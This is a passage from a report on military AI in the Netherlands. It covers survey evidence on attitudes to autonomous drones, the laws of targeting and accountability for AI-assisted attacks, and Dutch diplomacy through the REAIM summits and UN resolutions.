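They also trusted the autonomous drone less, were more anxious about it and thought its actions showed less respect for human dignity. Yet they considered the attack equally fair in all versions. The same people died each time, so the concern about dignity must come from who or what carried out the attack rather than from its result, and better accuracy alone would probably not remove it.

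The survey had 239 usable responses, 149 from military personnel and 90 from civilian employees of the ministry. All but 12 of the respondents were men. Verdiesen recruited them through snowball sampling, with about 40 military personnel receiving a link and passing it on to others. People often pass such links to colleagues with similar jobs and opinions, and nobody knows how many received this one and ignored it. The survey therefore can't show what share of the ministry's staff feel anxious about autonomous weapons.

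Snowball sampling affects the comparison between the versions less, because respondents received one of them at random. The unequal group sizes are a bigger problem, since 96 people completed the version with the basic autonomous drone and only 64 completed the one with a human operator. Verdiesen suggests that some people expected a survey about autonomous weapons and gave up when they got a story about an ordinary drone. If so, the remaining groups might have differed from the start. Faulty software could also explain the gap, and would be a less serious problem.

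The researchers also surveyed 294 civilians, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got similar results. According to *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, both groups felt more anxiety about autonomous weapons, and saw less respect for human dignity in them, than they did with drones that had human operators. This makes it less likely that the findings apply only to one circle of Dutch officers. But the civilians were not a representative sample of the Dutch public, which Verdiesen recommended surveying next.

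### Public opinion in other countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger and more recent survey from outside the lab, which did not include the Netherlands. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland.

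Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three did not involve lethal force: analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The others were finding targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

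The fully autonomous defence system had the least support in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. An autonomous weapon for attack might have been rated lower.

General optimism about AI was the best predictor of support. Each extra point on the scale for AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses as a whole, but was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more in favour of military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may want their own country to have a dangerous technology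 if its enemies will, though a survey at a single moment can't establish whether this is the reason.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, so Dutch respondents would probably rank the six uses in a similar order. But the conclusion that unease is concentrated on autonomous killing depends partly on which uses were listed. The list did not include AI that manipulates public opinion, which the experts in the repertory-grid study condemned most.

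In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) made 1,980 Australians choose between values by giving them a limited budget to improve two systems, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that can drop bombs. About a third of the participants opposed autonomous military systems when asked directly, but these opponents varied widely in how much human control they chose for their designs. Participants also cared about reliability and about being able to verify what a system does and get it back. Two of the researchers work at Delft, but the study is not credited to the lab.

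The budget shows priorities that a for-or-against question would hide. But participants were asked to improve the systems, not to decide whether anyone should build them, so an opponent who spent money on a more reliable bomber drone may still have opposed it.

### Opinions and behaviour

Surveys about hypothetical systems are good at showing which features change people's judgements. If two comparable groups read stories that differ in only one detail, that detail probably explains any difference in their judgements. With a representative sample, surveys can also measure public support for a policy at the time. The ministry would need both kinds of evidence to know whether citizens accept its plans.

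Such surveys can't show whether a system works or whether its operators would stay in control. Verdiesen's respondents knew that the driver was an insurgent and that five children had died. An operator has to decide with less information, without knowing the outcome, and often quickly. People's opinions may also change once they have worked with a system or seen it fail.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that observed people's choices in realistic simulations because earlier research had relied only on surveys. Its findings suggest that people don't always take information from a decision-support system into account. But many of the triage participants changed their decisions to match the advice. A useful next study for the lab's own work on decision support would put soldiers in a simulation, give them some wrong advice and record when they follow it.

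## Legal research and Dutch diplomacy on military AI

If a commander follows bad advice from an AI system and civilians die, lawyers have to work out whether anyone broke the law. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds the Netherlands. The rules apply regardless of what weapons or software an army uses, even though the drafters did not have AI in mind.

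In a hypothetical example, a decision-support system combines drone video, phone signals and old intelligence reports, and flags a house as a possible enemy command post. The commander has ten minutes to decide whether to bomb it.

### The rules for an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objectives, but not on civilians or civilian buildings. When in doubt about whether a house serves a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it doesn't.

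Even a fairly accurate system can make this rule hard to follow. Suppose the software scans 1,000 buildings, of which the enemy uses 20. If it recognises 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the civilian buildings, it will propose 18 military targets and about 20 civilian ones. More than half of its proposed targets would be civilian, even though it classified about 98 percent of the buildings correctly. Poor training data can make this worse. According to an article in Just Security, an online law journal, a system trained on biased data may misidentify targets systematically.

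Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the house really is a command post but a family lives upstairs, software might estimate how many people are inside. Commanders must still judge how much harm the military advantage would justify, and the protocol contains no formula for this. If the screen shows a precise estimate of deaths but no information about the target's value, a commander could easily treat a low number as permission to attack.

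Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and times that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. In the example, an officer might look at the latest video, check how old the phone signals are, or wait until the family leaves. Ten minutes may be enough to check one proposed target but not thirty. An army that uses AI to find targets faster therefore needs more people to check them, or has to accept that it can't attack them all. As in the triage experiment, the people checking may not have time to read the software's explanations.

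Article 36 of the protocol applies earlier, when a state studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must then determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It is debatable whether this covers the system in the example, since software that only gives advice doesn't destroy anything. But if commanders regularly base attacks on its proposals, excluding it would leave a crucial part of the attack unreviewed. The protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't check them.

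### Who answers for a mistake

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including when they follow advice from software. But bombing the wrong house is not automatically unlawful if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. To convict the commander of a war crime, prosecutors would normally have to prove intent or knowledge, which is difficult if the commander honestly trusted a plausible recommendation. Convicting the engineer who chose the software's training data would usually be even harder. A family could therefore die because of several people's poor decisions, even if none of those people were guilty of a crime.

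Lawyers call this an "accountability gap" and disagree about how to close it. Geiß and Lahmann (2024), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, summarise two proposals from their contributors. Binxin Zhang thinks states should adopt specific new rules on developing and using AI systems, because stretching the current law would lead to implausible interpretations. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias rely on existing duties of due diligence, which require states to prevent or reduce harm. Due diligence has the practical advantage of not requiring a new treaty, but it mostly puts the burden on the state and would not establish which person should have stopped the attack.

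### Compliance by design

Another chapter of the handbook, *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control* (2024) by Berenice Boutin and Taylor Woodcock, deals with the stage before anyone uses the system. Boutin and Woodcock seek to clarify meaningful human control by asking how it can support existing international law and how it relates to human agency and responsibility. They want the concept to cover military AI in general, including systems that only influence decisions. They propose "compliance by design", which means taking legal requirements into account while developing a system.

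The chapter comes from the Asser Institute's DILEMA project, not from the lab. An NWO programme on responsible innovation funds DILEMA, which studies how AI can support soldiers' judgement without replacing it. According to the Asser Institute, DILEMA's partners include TNO, HCSS and the Ministry of Defence, which also belong to the lab. Unlike the lab, DILEMA also has a defence company, Thales Nederland, and a peace organisation, PAX, as partners.

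For the system in the example, developers could make the screen show the age of each piece of information. They could also block any proposal if nobody has recently checked for civilians, and limit the number of proposals to what the staff can verify. Jonathan Kwik, Tomasz Zurek and Tom van Engers extend this idea in a 2022 paper published by the Asser Institute. They outline a hypothetical targeting system that combines learning from data with explicit legal knowledge, and discuss the legal tests and variables it would need.

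Compliance by design has an advantage over methods in which each project writes its own requirements. The law comes from outside the project, so an auditor can check whether the system helps people obey it, as well as whether the team followed its own plan. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) could give the auditor a checklist. Kwik reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and identified five core elements of control, including awareness and "weaponeering", the choice of a suitable weapon and way of using it.

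The main difficulty is that the law leaves important terms open. The protocol sets no limit for "excessive" harm that an engineer could program. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* argues that AI will make some of these indeterminate elements more objective. That could make attacks easier to review, but whoever chose the limit would be deciding in advance what the treaty leaves to people's judgement in each case. Compliance by design therefore works best for duties that developers can state clearly, such as showing how old the information is, and is much less suitable for proportionality.

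AI models also change after a review. *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, describes how armed forces constantly modify and retrain their models, and how this also shapes legal norms. The promise of gradual improvement can hide problems that retraining won't fix. If engineers retrain the targeting software after reviewers approve it, its error rate may change. Armed forces would have to decide which updates require a new review, since reviewing every small change might take longer than developing it.

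Better average performance would not solve the legal problem either. In work that the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* describes, Klaudia Klonowska and Woodcock question whether comparing humans with AI helps decide if an attack is lawful. This is a reasonable objection to relying only on the performance tests that Cummings recommends for weapons. A system might make fewer mistakes than officers over 1,000 buildings, but a commander could still break the law by failing to check one of them. Such tests can help a ministry decide whether to buy a system, but they can't replace precautions in an individual attack.

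### Legal publications from the lab

Lawyers at Leiden University have written most of the legal publications visibly connected to the lab. The university's project page lists Henning Lahmann as the contact for ELSA Lab Defence, and his staff page lists the lab as the publisher of two reports. Lahmann, Bart Custers and B.I. Scott wrote the first, a 2023 research memo on design methods for the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. The second is a 2024 report on the same subject, labelled "Version 2.0".

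The three lawyers wrote the second report with Filippo Santoni de Sio, who had helped develop the "tracking" and "tracing" conditions; Marlijn Heijnen, who had helped develop the feedback loop; and Ivana Akrum, who had helped develop the first draft of an ELSA methodology. Their collaboration is the clearest sign that these ideas came together in the lab, although it does not make the earlier publications the lab's work. Both reports are about method, so they are less specifically legal than their authors' backgrounds might suggest.

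The same three lawyers have published several articles together, but Leiden's list does not show whether the lab paid for them. The most relevant is *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* (2025), because an early warning system against cognitive warfare is one of the lab's use cases. Lahmann also wrote a 2024 blog post on the subject, with "beware of the algorithmic ministry of truth" in its title.

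Such a system worries lawyers because detecting a foreign influence campaign might require the armed forces to monitor what large numbers of citizens write. Someone would also have to decide which opinions were part of the campaign, and a citizen who sincerely agreed with a hostile government could look much like a paid agent. The law of targeting is little help because nobody is attacking a building or a person, so privacy and freedom of expression matter more. The lab's Leiden contact publicly criticises the kind of system the lab studies, which is an encouraging sign of the lab's independence.

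Another article by the group, *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025), concerns shared responsibilities for AI and other complex technologies. Applied to the bombed house, its title suggests that the ministry, the software supplier and the officer who approved the attack might each be partly responsible, so the problem could be dividing responsibility among them. Sharing responsibility would help the family get compensation only if a court could hear their claim, and it would not make anyone guilty of a crime.

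The three also wrote *Drone regulation and AI law* (2024), about how European Union rules on drones and AI fit together. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it has limited direct relevance to the armed forces, but it matters more for drones with both civilian and military uses.

### The REAIM summits

Dutch diplomacy on military AI predates the lab. In December 2021, shortly before the lab won its grant, two bodies that advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law published a joint report on autonomous weapons, recommending a ban on fully autonomous ones and rules for partially autonomous ones.

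In 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Dutch government wanted to discuss more than autonomous weapons, involve companies and researchers as well as states, and give the diplomacy new momentum. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it.

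Each summit produced a legally non-binding text for states to endorse. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports how many states endorsed the first two texts, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the supporters of the third.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 |
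| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 |

The Netherlands endorsed the A Coruña text, as did France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and South Korea. China and the United States did not, and RSIS notes that this was the first REAIM text without the support of either. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story carried by Dawn (Waldersee, 2026). The story cites delegates who said that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate. The low number of signatures may therefore reflect doubts about the alliance as well as about the text.

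The text contains 20 principles. States affirm that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI, and promise risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. They should also share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government decides how much to reveal. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) says "the time has come" to put the principles of the two earlier texts into practice, and stresses the need to help countries develop their own policies and guidelines. The lab's design method might help with this.

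In February 2026 RSIS doubted whether there would be another summit. Kenya has since announced that it will hold a fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests the organisers use it to give countries in the global south more access to the people who develop the technology.

### The Dutch resolutions at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where Russia and other states outside REAIM could take part. In 2024 their first resolution on military AI won 159 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, with two against and five abstentions, according to HCSS. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states and others and write a report (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, 2026).

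A second resolution in 2025 provided for three days of informal discussions about that report. Russia and the United States opposed the resolution, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). China voted in favour. The discussions took place in Geneva in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) described them as the first of their kind under UN auspices.

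Russia attended and criticised REAIM as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. The United States stayed away. It had argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process open to all, and many preferred a formal working group.

On 30 October 2026 the committee adopted a third Dutch and Korean resolution with the support of 171 states. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. It is not yet clear whether this will become the working group that many states wanted. Support for discussing military AI has grown at the UN while support for the REAIM texts has shrunk. One likely reason is that voting for a discussion commits a state to much less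 than endorsing 20 principles does.

### Links between the lab and the diplomacy

Several of the lab's partners take part in this diplomacy. TNO published a position paper for the 2023 summit. HCSS is the secretariat of the Global Commission on REAIM, for which Meerveld and Lindelauf wrote their note on the MARC framework. Jeroen van den Hoven, Santoni de Sio's co-author, is a member of the commission, and Lindelauf advises it.

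The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, on 24 September 2025, after 18 months of work. A piece of the same title by the think tank HCSS describes an event at which the commission and the Dutch government discussed the report with others at the UN. The title resembles the lab's approach, but the idea of designing systems responsibly is older than both, and many other researchers use it.

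The Asser Institute has more direct links. According to the institute, its DILEMA project held a workshop with the lab on rules of engagement for military AI and ran a session at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. Woodcock and a colleague, Marta Bo, also took part in the UN discussions in Geneva, where Bo welcomed the attention to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons (Asser Institute, 2026). The institute does not credit the lab with the Seoul session or the Geneva contribution.

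All this shows that the lab's researchers have access to diplomats, but there seems to be no public evidence that the lab's work changed a diplomatic text. It is particularly unlikely to have changed the 2023 Call to Action, because the lab had started only about five months before the summit. For the later texts, good evidence would be a draft that changed after the lab commented on it, or a diplomat who credited one of its reports. The presence of the people involved proves very little on its own, because they have so many other roles.

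### Do voluntary principles delay a treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 parties. Many states want a binding agreement. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for one by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters in November 2026.

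Some of these states could reasonably fear that voluntary principles are a distraction, because a government can endorse them and appear responsible without taking on any obligation. Just Security reports that some states think the various initiatives are producing no meaningful results while the technology advances rapidly. It also warns that overlapping talks can exhaust diplomats and are unlikely to help states agree on binding rules. The American record supports the worry about voluntary commitments, since the United States endorsed the Seoul text but not the next one, and has suspended work on its own political declaration on military AI.

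The Dutch government does not seem to have answered this criticism directly, but it presents the two efforts as compatible. In *UNGA 1C80*, a 2025 statement at the UN, its representative praised the shared commitment to "tangible progress" in the talks on autonomous weapons and then proposed the informal discussions on military AI. HCSS argues explicitly that different forums can reinforce each other if governments coordinate them. HCSS works for the commission that the Dutch government set up, so it is not a neutral judge.

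The government also has a good practical defence. A Dutch diplomat chaired the weapons talks, and in September 2026 all 128 parties reached consensus on a text that could lead to rules. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats and arms control experts saw this as the most substantial progress in more than ten years, although the text is not binding. In November the parties agreed to develop rules by 2028. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakness of that agreement to Russian opposition. Russia was never part of REAIM, and abandoning the summits would not have changed the weapons convention's consensus rule, which lets a single country block a decision.

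REAIM may still have taken time away from work on a treaty. Diplomats and ministers have limited time, and nobody knows what they would have achieved if they had spent all of it on a treaty. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover the system that proposed the house, because a commander makes the final decision. The REAIM principles cover such systems but are not binding. The strongest version of the criticism is therefore that the Netherlands has not proposed binding rules for decision support, even though it has already persuaded many states that these systems pose a problem.
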